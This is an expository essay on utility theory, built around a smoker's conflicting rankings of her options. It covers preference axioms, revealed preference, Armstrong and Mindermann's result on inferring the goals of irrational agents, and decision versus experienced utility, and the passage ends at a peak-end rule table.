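# Evaluated and unevaluated desires: whose preferences count in utility theory

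## Desires, preferences and utility: the basic concepts

Utility theory represents what a person wants by assigning numbers to options, with higher numbers for the options the person ranks higher. Economists use it to predict what people will buy, decision theorists to work out what a rational person would choose, and moral philosophers to think about how well a life is going. All of them need a ranking to start from, and most people could rank the same options in more than one way.

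Ana, a smoker, can have a cigarette, a piece of nicotine gum or nothing at the end of a working day, and she has the cigarette. She judges that she should not. She also wishes that she did not want to, which is a separate attitude because it is about herself rather than about cigarettes. After a year without smoking, she would rank the three options in yet another way.

| Ana's ranking | Top | Middle | Bottom |
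|---|---|---|---|
| What she chooses | cigarette | gum | nothing |
| What she judges best | nothing | gum | cigarette |
| What she wishes she wanted | nothing | – | gum and cigarette, tied |
| What she would prefer after a year | nothing | cigarette | gum |

The last two rows need explaining. Ana would like to be free of nicotine, so in the ranking she wishes she had, gum is no better than a cigarette. After a year, she would have no use for the gum, but an occasional cigarette at a wedding would still have some appeal. Which of the four rankings should her utility function represent?

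### Desires and preferences

A desire is a motivating attitude towards one thing or state of affairs. Ana, for example, wants a cigarette and also wants healthy lungs. Philosophers disagree about what this attitude consists of, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts their theories by the feature each treats as essential. The most widely held view is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this view, Ana wants a cigarette all through a long meeting because she would go out and light one if she could. A rival view is that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be.

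A third family of theories ties desire to the good. The simplest holds that to desire something is to believe it good. Ana is a problem for this theory because she believes smoking is bad and wants to smoke anyway. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie independently proposed a version that fits her case better, on which a desire is an appearance of goodness. An appearance can survive a contrary belief, as when a stick half under water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Stampe also objects to the action-based view. A tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault may, through nerves, become disposed to serve that way, even though she does not want to double-fault.

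A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that "is desired", by contrast, evaluates only one item. Ana can consistently desire both a cigarette and healthy lungs, but she cannot, at one moment and in one sense of "prefer", both strictly prefer a cigarette to nothing and strictly prefer nothing to a cigarette. Someone moving from desires to preferences must therefore settle the conflict, or at least specify the sense of "prefer".

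The standard definitions do not settle which of Ana's attitudes is her preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists understand a preference as a kind of judgement, typically that one option is more desirable than another, and they take this judgement to explain what the person chooses. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe preferences as mental states with the causal power to guide choice. Usually the judgement and the cause coincide, and nobody notices the difference. But on reflection Ana judges it better to have nothing, while the state that moves her hand favours the cigarette, so a definition that requires one attitude to be both the judgement and the explanation of her choice does not clearly apply to her.

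### What makes a ranking coherent

In this field, an axiom is a consistency condition that a theory of rational choice imposes on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either ranks one above the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, paying the dealer 10 cents each time. She agreed to every trade, but she leaves with the stamp she brought and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she would always pay some sum, however small, for the next swap, and not everyone accepts this.

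Each row of Ana's table is transitive on its own, but combining the rows produces a cycle. Ana chooses a cigarette over gum and gum over nothing, yet she judges that having nothing is better than having a cigarette. Taking some of her comparisons from her behaviour and the rest from her opinions therefore risks producing a ranking that no utility function can represent.

Completeness has fewer defenders than transitivity. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, finds compelling grounds for transitivity but denies that rationality requires completeness, because people often cannot compare two options or have no need to, and sometimes they ought to wait, for example when they will soon receive decisive information. He is more sympathetic to the weaker requirement that a person be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without overturning the comparisons she has already made.

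### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that the order of the numbers matches a preference ranking. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. The function is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Ana's choices rank a cigarette above gum and gum above nothing, so we can assign these options 3, 2 and 1, or equally 300, 2 and 1.

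Ordinal numbers are not enough to compare risky choices. Suppose one gamble gives even chances of options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Relabelling the 5 as 10 keeps the four options in the same order, so it represents the same preferences among them. But the second gamble's average is now 5, so it looks better than the first.

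A cardinal utility function also records the relative size of the gaps between options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure those gaps with lotteries. Set Ana's utility for nothing at 0 and for a cigarette at 1; these two choices are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Now offer her, on an evening when she wants to smoke, either the gum for certain or a lottery that pays out a cigarette with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. When *p* is high she takes the lottery, and when it is tiny she takes the gum. Suppose she is indifferent when *p* is 1/4. Then

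u(gum) = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4.

Gum is a quarter of the way up the scale from nothing to a cigarette. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 instead, gum would be at 2, still a quarter of the way up.

The calculation assumes that Ana values a lottery at its expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem replaces that assumption with four conditions on her preferences: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that for any three options ranked from best to worst, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. This guarantees that Ana has a point of indifference. Independence requires that mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third does not change their order. If Ana prefers a cigarette to gum, she must also prefer a coin toss between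 a cigarette and nothing to a coin toss between gum and nothing.

The theorem is that if a person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions, there are numbers for the outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Choosing a zero and a unit fixes these numbers. If her preferences break any of the conditions, no such numbers exist.

People do break them, and not obviously out of stupidity. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard case in the 1950s. In one version there are 100 numbered tickets and two separate choices:

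| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because lottery 2 guarantees $2,400 and lottery 1 risks leaving them with nothing, yet they prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so by independence that column should not affect the choice. Without it, the two choices are identical. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money fits both preferences. Some theorists conclude that these people are making a mistake, others that independence is too strong a requirement.

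### What the theorem takes for granted

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts that until the early twentieth century most writers understood utility as a psychological quantity, often pleasure and the absence of pain. On that view, Ana prefers an option because it gives her more of that quantity. The economist Vilfredo Pareto then argued that social scientists should consider only the order in which people rank things, since nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In the modern theory, the theorist starts with Ana's preferences and constructs utility numbers to match them, so it would be circular to explain her smoking by the high utility she gets from it.

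The theorem therefore gives no basis for choosing between Ana's rankings. We can apply the same procedure to her calm judgement. Having nothing now has a utility of 1 and a cigarette 0. Suppose she judges gum to be exactly as good as a lottery with a 9/10 chance of nothing and a 1/10 chance of a cigarette. Gum then has a utility of 9/10. If her judgements about other lotteries also satisfy the axioms, she has a second utility function, as well-formed as the one she acts on when she goes out to the balcony, and the two disagree about almost everything. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, but not where they came from (a school friend, an advertisement, nicotine withdrawal) or whether the person who has them approves of them.

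The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory calls the theory a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. This approach reflects David Hume's view that reason alone can neither move a person to act nor oppose a passion. Many of his followers infer that a preference is open to criticism only if it clashes with other preferences or rests on a false belief. Ana knows the effects of smoking, and her taste for cigarettes may meet neither condition.

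### Three jobs for one number

This omission matters more because utility has at least three uses: predicting what a person will choose, advising her on what to choose, and measuring how well off she is. In Ana's case, these uses diverge.

The corner shop owner deciding how many packets to order needs the ranking shown by Ana's choices. What she thinks of her habit is irrelevant to him unless it changes what she buys. The same ranking would be a poor basis for her doctor's advice, because it would lead him to recommend that she continue. Advice has to connect with something Ana regards as a reason, which here is her judgement about what is best.

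Even so, Ana's present judgement may not settle what an adviser should recommend if the plan in question is to quit smoking. Bradley observes that a person may judge today that it would be good to see the dentist next week, but judge next week that it is best to avoid the dentist. The difference in time alone does not show which judgement is better. Strohmaier and Messerli raise the same difficulty when they ask which preferences a student should consult in choosing a course, since her preferred career may change during her studies. After a year without cigarettes, Ana would in some respects be a better judge of life without them than she is now, but a worse judge of how great a burden the year would be.

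Measuring welfare is harder still. One might count Ana as better off the more her preferences are satisfied, but the result then depends heavily on whether the cigarette counts as a satisfied preference or a defeated one. One might instead use experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels while she lives through it, but this need not match any row of the table. Utility functions also do not show, without further assumptions, which of two people is better off. A neighbour who answered every lottery question exactly as Ana does would get the same utility function, even if the three options ranged from bad to slightly less bad for him and from misery to bliss for her.

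Some preferences are not about oneself. Suppose Ana smokes outside in the rain to protect her flatmate's lungs. She prefers to do this, but it is no part of her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences concludes from cases like this that preference cannot be strongly tied to both welfare and choice. The economist Amartya Sen had already made this point in *Rational Fools* (1977). He describes a theory in which a single ordering is supposed to represent a person's interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual behaviour. Sen writes that someone with no use for distinctions between these "must be a bit of a fool".

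Part of the reason for expecting one ranking to support both forecasts and advice is the assumption that people are largely rational. According to the textbook chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, economists who add this hypothesis can also use a model of how people ought to form preferences and choose in factual economics. If people mostly do what they have most reason to do, the forecast and the advice will mostly agree, although they disagree in Ana's case.

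The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that no single interpretation of utility can do all the jobs on his slightly different list (guiding the chooser, assessing her, and predicting or explaining what she does). Under one proposal he examines, a person has a preference only where her choices and her words agree. Ana's do not, so she must decide which to endorse. But to decide, she needs a preference about which to endorse, and under the proposal she cannot have one.

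Bermúdez goes on to argue that the jobs cannot be separated, so a theory that cannot do all of them can do none. Buchak (2009), reviewing his *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds his earlier claim largely convincing and this one much less so. She replies that an assessor can use facts the chooser does not have, so a theory might be good for assessing choices without being useful for making them. That seems right about Ana as well, since the shopkeeper's forecast does not become wrong because the doctor needs a different ranking. One person can have several utility functions as long as each is labelled, but problems arise when someone measures one and draws conclusions about another.

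### Evaluated and unevaluated desires

Some of the differences between Ana's rankings come from whether she has ever examined her desires, which the numbers don't show. A desire is evaluated if its holder has examined it and either endorsed or rejected it, and unevaluated otherwise.

Suppose Ana buys coffee, cigarettes and a birthday card for her brother. She has thought about her brother and decided that she wants to stay close to him, so that desire is evaluated and endorsed. She has also thought about the cigarettes and decided against them, so her desire for them is evaluated and rejected. She has never considered whether she ought to want coffee, so that desire is unevaluated.

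A person can evaluate a desire, reject it and still have it, though "evaluated" can easily sound like praise. Ana's craving for cigarettes is among the desires she has examined most thoroughly. She even has a second-order desire, a desire about another desire, to be rid of it, and she still buys the packet. A rule that counts only evaluated desires would therefore count her craving. If the rule is meant to cover only desires that people endorse, it should say "endorsed". People may also endorse desires they haven't yet evaluated. If someone asked Ana about her desire for coffee, she might well endorse it.

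How sharply evaluated desires differ from unevaluated ones depends partly on what a desire is. If wanting coffee is only a disposition to go and get some, then Ana's desire involves no assessment until she stops to think. If Stampe and Oddie are right that wanting coffee consists in its appearing good, then coffee already appears good to Ana before she examines her desire, but she has not yet asked whether to trust that appearance.

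It is also unclear how reflection would affect Ana's ranking. Suppose she has never compared a quiet evening at home with an evening at her brother's. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that a person can fill in exactly one way, gaps that she can fill in several ways, and gaps that she cannot fill at all, because the options differ in ways she cannot weigh against each other. If only one answer is open to Ana, reflection may uncover a preference she already had. If several are open, reflection creates a new preference, and she might have formed a different one had she thought it over on another day.

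## Inferring preferences from choices

If reflection can create a preference as well as uncover one, asking people what they want may influence their answer. Many economists have instead looked at what people choose. A revealed preference is a ranking that an observer infers from someone's choices. Ana's is cigarette, then gum, then nothing, as in the first row of the table.

Paul Samuelson started this programme in 1938. By then economists had largely followed Pareto in giving up on measuring pleasure, but they still explained demand by an unobservable ranking in the consumer's head. Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of demand from conditions on purchases alone. He got only part of the way, as Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Hendrik Houthakker finished the derivation in 1950 with a stronger condition, which showed that the new theory and the old one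 had the same implications for demand. The programme was meant to rid economics of utility, but it gave economists better ways to construct utility functions.

### The consistency axioms

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $1 a kilo and pears $2, and he buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and he buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears.

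| | Cost of 2 apples, 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples, 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Monday (apples $1, pears $2) | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Tuesday (apples $2, pears $1) | $8 | $10 (bought) |

On both Monday and Tuesday, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left, so he seems to prefer each basket to the other. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who buys A when B is affordable never buys B when A is affordable.

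The generalised axiom also covers chains of choices. If the shopper buys A when he could afford B, and on another day buys B when he could afford C, then A is indirectly revealed preferred to C. The axiom requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, he never buys B when A would have cost strictly less. The word "strictly" allows for indifference, since two baskets at the same price may be equally good.

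In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this one condition is enough. Given any finite list of purchases with their prices, there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget if, and only if, the purchases satisfy the generalised axiom. (Concave means, roughly, that the function never favours extremes over mixtures.) The test is to look for a utility level *U* and a positive number *λ* for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases *i* and *j*

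U_i ≤ U_j + λ_j × (cost of basket i at prices j − cost of basket j at prices j).

For the fruit shopper, one inequality is U_Monday ≤ U_Tuesday + λ_Tuesday × (8 − 10), which means Monday's basket must have lower utility than Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, the other inequality means Tuesday's basket must have lower utility than Monday's, so no numbers can satisfy both.

His choices would have been consistent if he had bought more of the cheaper fruit each day. Suppose he buys 4 kilos of apples and 3 of pears on Monday, and 3 of apples and 4 of pears on Tuesday. Each basket costs $10 on the day he buys it and would have cost $11 on the other day. With $10 to spend each day, he could not have afforded either basket on the other day, so his choices do not conflict. One utility function that fits them scores each basket by its cost at Monday's or Tuesday's prices, whichever is lower. Both of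 his baskets score 10, and nothing he could have afforded on either day scores more.

### How consistent people are

Real choices nearly always contain some violations, so economists also measure how bad the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction to which the budgets can be shrunk so that every violation disappears. The first fruit shopper scores 0.8, because with $8 instead of $10 he would have had no money left after buying the other basket.

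Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, ran this test on 93 students and staff at Berkeley. In each of 50 rounds, a subject divided tokens between two accounts by choosing a point on a line. The slope of the line, which set the relative price of the accounts, changed from round to round. After each choice, the computer picked one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round and paid the subject 50 cents for each token earned in that round.

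To find out what score would be impressive, the experimenters simulated 25,000 subjects who chose points at random. Their scores averaged 0.60, and only 12 exceeded 0.9. Most of the real subjects scored only a little below 1, though nine scored below 0.80. With 10 rounds instead of 50, a fifth of the random choosers would have been perfectly consistent, so an experiment with few rounds can make even random choices look rational.

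The subjects were consistent in different ways. One nearly always put equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts, which guarantees the same payout either way. Another, with a few exceptions, spent equal amounts on each account. Many mixed safe choices with all-or-nothing bets.

A subject can get a high score even if her ranking is not sensible. A subject who puts everything in the first account in every round, whatever the prices, scores a perfect 1 because her choices fit a utility function that counts only the tokens in that account. But when the two accounts are equally likely to pay and the first is more expensive, she could have had the same chance of winning more tokens by betting on the second.

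Consistent choices do not show that a person endorses her preferences. Ana may buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises and more when it falls, and never violate the generalised axiom of revealed preference, while wishing she could quit. Her purchases need not reveal that wish. Thoma (2021) notes in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that researchers have applied the same theory to rats and pigeons with some success. Pigeons presumably do not evaluate their own desires.

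Endorsement does not guarantee consistency either. If the fruit shopper read something on Monday night that turned him against pears, he could endorse both purchases, since each matched his tastes at the time. He would still fail the consistency test, because it assumes that his tastes stayed the same.

### What choices leave open

Even a consistent record of purchases, like the second shopper's, fits many rankings. One function that fits his record scores each basket by the smaller of its two costs, so 6 kilos of apples and 6 kilos of pears tie at 6. Another function subtracts 10 from both costs, multiplies the Tuesday result by 3, and again takes the smaller number. It fits his purchases equally well, but it scores the apples at −4 and the pears at −12, so the apples rank higher. More shopping trips would narrow the range of possible rankings, and this kind of ignorance is the least worrying.

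Gaps in a ranking are harder to detect. If Ana has to choose between the evening at home and the evening at her brother's, which she has never compared, she will pick one, and an observer will record a preference. From that one evening, the observer could not tell whether she had a settled view or picked at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory makes the general point that if preferences are only dispositions to choose, they are automatically complete, because a person must always choose.

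A choice also depends on what the chooser believes. Beck uses the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Someone who inferred from this that Sam likes wasabi would make bad predictions about his next meal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes from such cases that we can infer preferences from choices only if we already know the chooser's beliefs. Inferring those beliefs from choices, in turn, requires knowing the preferences.

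### Menus and descriptions

Amartya Sen, who criticised the programme from 1973 onwards, gave two cases in 1993 in which adding an option changes the choice between the original ones. A dinner guest offered the last apple in a bowl politely takes nothing, but she would take an apple if there were two. She therefore chooses nothing over an apple in one case and the same apple over nothing in the other, which violates the weak axiom even though her behaviour is polite and reasonable. In the second example, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. He would have gone home if the acquaintance had offered tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine would have changed what he knew about his host.

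John Broome responds that the options need to be described properly. Taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, and having tea with a man who keeps cocaine in the house is a different option from having tea with a man who doesn't. Once the descriptions include what matters, the guest's choices no longer conflict.

It is hard to know how finely to distinguish outcomes. If "pears on Monday" and "pears on Tuesday" are different goods, the first fruit shopper was consistent after all, and so is everyone else, whatever they do. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. That seems a sensible limit, but an observer cannot apply it just by watching the guest. He also needs a view about what it is reasonable to care about, and Samuelson's programme was attractive because it did not require one.

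In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood objects that finer descriptions also undermine the measurement of utility. He borrows a case from Broome in which someone cannot rank a career in the army against a career in the church. Offered only these two, she regards both as eligible. When she is also offered an army career with $500 more in salary, she rules out the ordinary army career because the new option is plainly better, but the church remains eligible. If preferring is a matter of which options one treats as eligible, she now prefers the church to the ordinary army career, though she did not before the third option was added.

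Treating "the army when the only alternative is the church" and "the army when a better-paid army post is available" as different options conflicts with the standard method for measuring utility, which puts the same outcome into many different lotteries. Ana's gum had a utility of 1/4 because she compared it with a gamble between a cigarette and nothing, and the cigarette in that gamble had to be the same outcome as the cigarette in other gambles. If every outcome is defined partly by the available alternatives, no outcome can appear in two different choices, and the lotteries that the theorem needs do not exist.

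This objection is effective against building the entire menu into every option. It is weaker against adding only the features that matter, such as whether the apple is the last one, since a guest could encounter a last apple in many different choices. The career case is harder to handle this way, because nothing about life in the army changes when a better-paid post becomes available.

### Goals and mistakes

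All these problems arise even if people always pursue their goals competently. Dropping that assumption makes matters much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that watches a person and tries to work out what she wants. They assume it knows what she would do in every possible situation, so more data cannot help.

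An explanation of a person's behaviour can have two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, which specifies what she does in every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. An explanation fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

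The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

Ana's evening cigarette shows what this means.

| What Ana is after | How she gets from goals to actions |
|---|---|
| smoking | picks the best option by her own standard |
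| giving up | gives in to cravings when she is tired |
| giving up | always picks the worst option by her own standard |
| nothing in particular | follows a fixed routine |

Every row ends with Ana on the balcony. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help an observer choose the second row, a familiar human story, over the last two, which seem silly. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits can generate π by running its planner on its reward function, so none can be much simpler than π. But given π, a few lines of code can build an explanation that gives Ana a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and has her take the highest immediate reward. This silly explanation is therefore about as simple as any that fits could be.

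A similar trick reverses Ana's goals. The planner −p is defined to return, for any reward function R, the policy that p returns for −R, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If "Ana wants to be healthy and plans in this way" fits her behaviour, so does "Ana wants to be ill and plans in the opposite way", and the second explanation is longer only by two minus signs. An observer guided by simplicity could therefore help Ana towards the opposite of what she wants.

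These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, since one could design a language to give any explanation a short code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the silly ones. It would have to contain much detail about human bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, even where people disagree. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's lotteries, they disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their answers after hearing an argument.

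Ana can say that she wants to give up smoking, but talking is also behaviour, and the policy π already includes everything she would say. Treating her complaint as a sincere report of her goals, and the cigarette as a lapse, requires an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they settle what counts as acting well or badly by a person's own standards. They do not think all such assumptions are equally good. People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and often agree, which suggests that they share assumptions they did not get from observation alone.

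Revealed preference theory also makes an assumption of this kind. It assumes that the planner picks the best available option, so the goals can be inferred from a person's choices. This gives the first row of the table. The assumption is probably close enough for someone choosing between brands of rice, but for Ana it rules out in advance the possibility that she smokes by mistake.

### Preference as a total comparative evaluation

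Hausman thinks that economists already use a better concept of preference, even if some of them describe it differently. On his account, a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation. It is comparative because it ranks options, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them. It is total because it includes everything the person considers relevant to the choice, including moral commitments, so explaining her choice requires adding only her beliefs and constraints. Preferences and beliefs together then cause choices, which would be impossible if preferences were the choices themselves.

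Economists also work with preferences between outcomes that people can't choose between. People vote because they prefer one candidate to another, though no single voter chooses who wins. In a game, one player's move may depend on how she ranks outcomes that only the other player can choose between. A theory that treats preferences as nothing more than choices can't account for either ranking.

The economist and philosopher Erik Angner objected that Hausman's account credits people with an implausible amount of weighing and combining. Hausman replies that nobody has a complete and transitive ranking of everything. Economists assume one as an idealisation, and they do not need a theory of how people would achieve it. A total evaluation also does not have to be careful. It can rest partly on a whim, and the person may abandon it after thinking again.

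A total evaluation can therefore rest on unevaluated desires. Beck observes that on Hausman's view nobody chooses against her preferences. Ana, who knows exactly what is in the packet, must then prefer the cigarette, and her judgement that having nothing would be better is just one consideration that was outweighed. Hausman's definition works well for Sam and the wasabi because it separates beliefs from preferences, but it does not help with Ana's case because her problem is not a false belief.

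### Whether motivation can be measured

Wedgwood doubts that any ordinary mental state could both motivate a person and be what a utility function measures. He is arguing against the Humean view from the previous section, on which rational choice serves whatever preferences a person happens to have. He considers three things that "preferring A to B" might mean.

Preferring A to B might mean liking A more, but likings are partial and so give no single ranking. A person can enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, without being irrational. Wedgwood argues that if a preference is instead a desire *all things considered*, it must come out of some kind of reasoning, which makes it more like a choice or a judgement than a feeling.

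Preferring might instead mean choosing, but the army and church case is a problem for that definition. It is also unclear what it would mean to choose A over B twice as strongly as C over D, the sort of comparison a cardinal utility function records.

The remaining possibility is that to prefer A to B is to judge A better. Believing that A is probably better is not enough. A person might think A slightly more likely than not to be better, but be certain that it is at most a little better and may be far worse. She should then choose B, because she should be guided by each option's expected goodness, which is how good it might be, weighted by how probable she thinks each possibility is. Rankings by expected goodness satisfy the coherence axioms, including transitivity. But her beliefs about what is good already determine these rankings, so preference and utility add nothing.

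Wedgwood's argument depends on leaving dispositions out. Many philosophers hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and an observer might be able to rank Ana's dispositions. Wedgwood sets them aside because he thinks rationality places weaker demands on dispositions than on actual attitudes. That is a reason not to call Ana irrational if her dispositions conflict, but it does not show that they could never be measured when they are consistent. He grants that economists may find it useful to ascribe preferences from behaviour alone. His conclusion is about what makes a choice rational, and on that question it gives a reason to attend to Ana's judgement over her craving.

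### In defence of revealed preference

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call these readings mentalism and behaviourism. Mentalism is the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, comparable to the electrons of physics, while behaviourism is the view that they merely redescribe what people do. Dietrich and List defend mentalism. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, denies that the two views are sharply distinct. He argues that if a mental state is just whatever plays a certain causal role, claims about it risk becoming claims about which circumstances lead to which behaviour.

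Thoma sides with the behaviourists, but not because she thinks mental states are unreal or unknowable. She gives the example of a woman who drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To treat these choices as consistent, a decision theorist must rank options such as "coffee on a day without a meeting". The woman probably has no attitude to anything so specific, but she likes coffee and wants to stay calm. If preferences only summarise choices, the theorist can describe the pattern in her choices without inventing attitudes for her, and then use it to infer her simpler desires. The same theory also covers people who choose by habit, on impulse or after long thought.

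Beck replies that a mental state need not be conscious. The woman's preference could be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings. On this reading, an ascription of preference can be wrong even if it fits every choice observed so far. Someone who had watched her only on quiet days might say that she always ranks coffee above tea. That claim would misdescribe the mechanism, and the observer would wrongly expect her to choose coffee before her next meeting.

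Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, responds to the objection from belief by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism. The observer must describe the options as the chooser sees them, so the description says that Sam chose what he took to be avocado cream. A feature belongs in the description if the choice would depend on whether the chooser believed it was present. Beck thinks this reintroduces preferences under another name, because the features that would change a choice are the ones the chooser's preferences respond to. But Thoma can accept that these are the same features. An observer can often find them by varying one at a time and watching what the chooser does, without any theory of why they matter to the chooser.

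Another objection is that the theory makes explanations of choice circular. If preferring the cigarette just is choosing it, then "Ana chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers that this objection, and the related complaint that the theory gives no causes, assume a view of explanation that the theory's defenders should reject. Vredenburgh argues that they should instead adopt a unificationist view, on which explaining something means fitting it into a pattern that covers many other things. The theory can then explain Ana's purchase tonight by fitting it into a pattern with her purchases last week, her response to the last price rise and the behaviour of other smokers.

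Thoma and Vredenburgh defend the use of the theory in empirical economics. Economists fit a utility function to the choices they have observed and use it to predict choices they have not. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel describe this as the usual procedure. The shopkeeper can use it to forecast his sales after a tax rise, but the doctor cannot base his advice on it, because he could not learn from any record of Ana's purchases whether she smokes by mistake.

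## Decision utility and experienced utility

The doctor might do better to find out how good each cigarette feels to Ana, how bad the craving is between cigarettes, and how long each feeling lasts. "Utility" originally referred to feelings like these. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham used the word for pleasure and pain, which he believed both govern what people do and show what they ought to do. Nineteenth-century economists kept this meaning. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would record a person's pleasure from moment to moment as a curve. The area under the curve over any period would be the quantity of happiness in that period.

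Later economists dropped Bentham's concept for two reasons. Like Pareto, they doubted that anyone could measure pleasure. They also thought that a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever gives her the most, so her choices already show what feels best to her. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) rejects both reasons. It argues that researchers can measure how experiences feel, and that people sometimes choose experiences that feel worse than the alternative.

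### Kinds of utility

"Back to Bentham?" calls the modern, choice-based concept decision utility and Bentham's concept experienced utility. It divides experienced utility further, because people can report a feeling as it happens or look back on it later.

| Term | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | the weight of an outcome in a choice | choices |
| Instant utility | how good or bad a moment feels | reports at the time, or physical signs |
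| Remembered utility | how good or bad a past episode seems | reports afterwards |
| Predicted utility | how good or bad a person expects an outcome to feel | beliefs beforehand |
| Total utility | how good or bad a whole episode was | instant utility, added up over time |

Suppose a man with severe amnesia has two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten. He is indifferent between the toasters, so they have the same decision utility. They also have the same predicted utility, since he expects no shock from either, but their experienced utilities are very different. His choices would never reveal this difference, but anyone watching him use the toasters could see it.

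The case for measuring pleasure and pain rests on a comparison with felt temperature. These feelings are equally private, yet psychologists have long studied how felt warmth depends on physical heat, because the relationship is similar from one person to the next. They find similar regularities in how pleasant sugar solutions taste and how much electric shocks hurt. The scales for temperature and pleasure also each have a natural zero, "neither hot nor cold" and "neither pleasant nor unpleasant."

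### Adding up moments

An example from Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) shows the appeal of adding up pain over time. If a course of nine painful daily injections is worse than a course of seven by the pain of two injections, then the suffering in a whole course is the sum of the pain of each injection.

*Back to Bentham?* derives the sum from three axioms. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode does not change its total utility. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an episode with a part that has higher total utility raises the total for the whole. Given some technical conditions, these axioms hold exactly when total utility ranks episodes by

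∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t. The function v never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value 0. It is needed because a rating of 8 may not be twice as bad as a rating of 4, and v converts the ratings into amounts that can be added.

Instead, people seem to judge an episode afterwards mostly by the average of its worst (or best) moment and its end, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. In an example with two unpleasant episodes, a person rates her discomfort from 0 to 10. We assume that each rating holds for five minutes and that the ratings can be added as they are.

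| | Ratings | Total discomfort | Peak-end average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter episode | 2, 5, 8 | 5 × (2 + 5 + 8) = 75 | (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 |
| Longer episode | 2, 5, 8, 4 | 5 × (2 + 5 + 8 + 4) = 95 | (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 |

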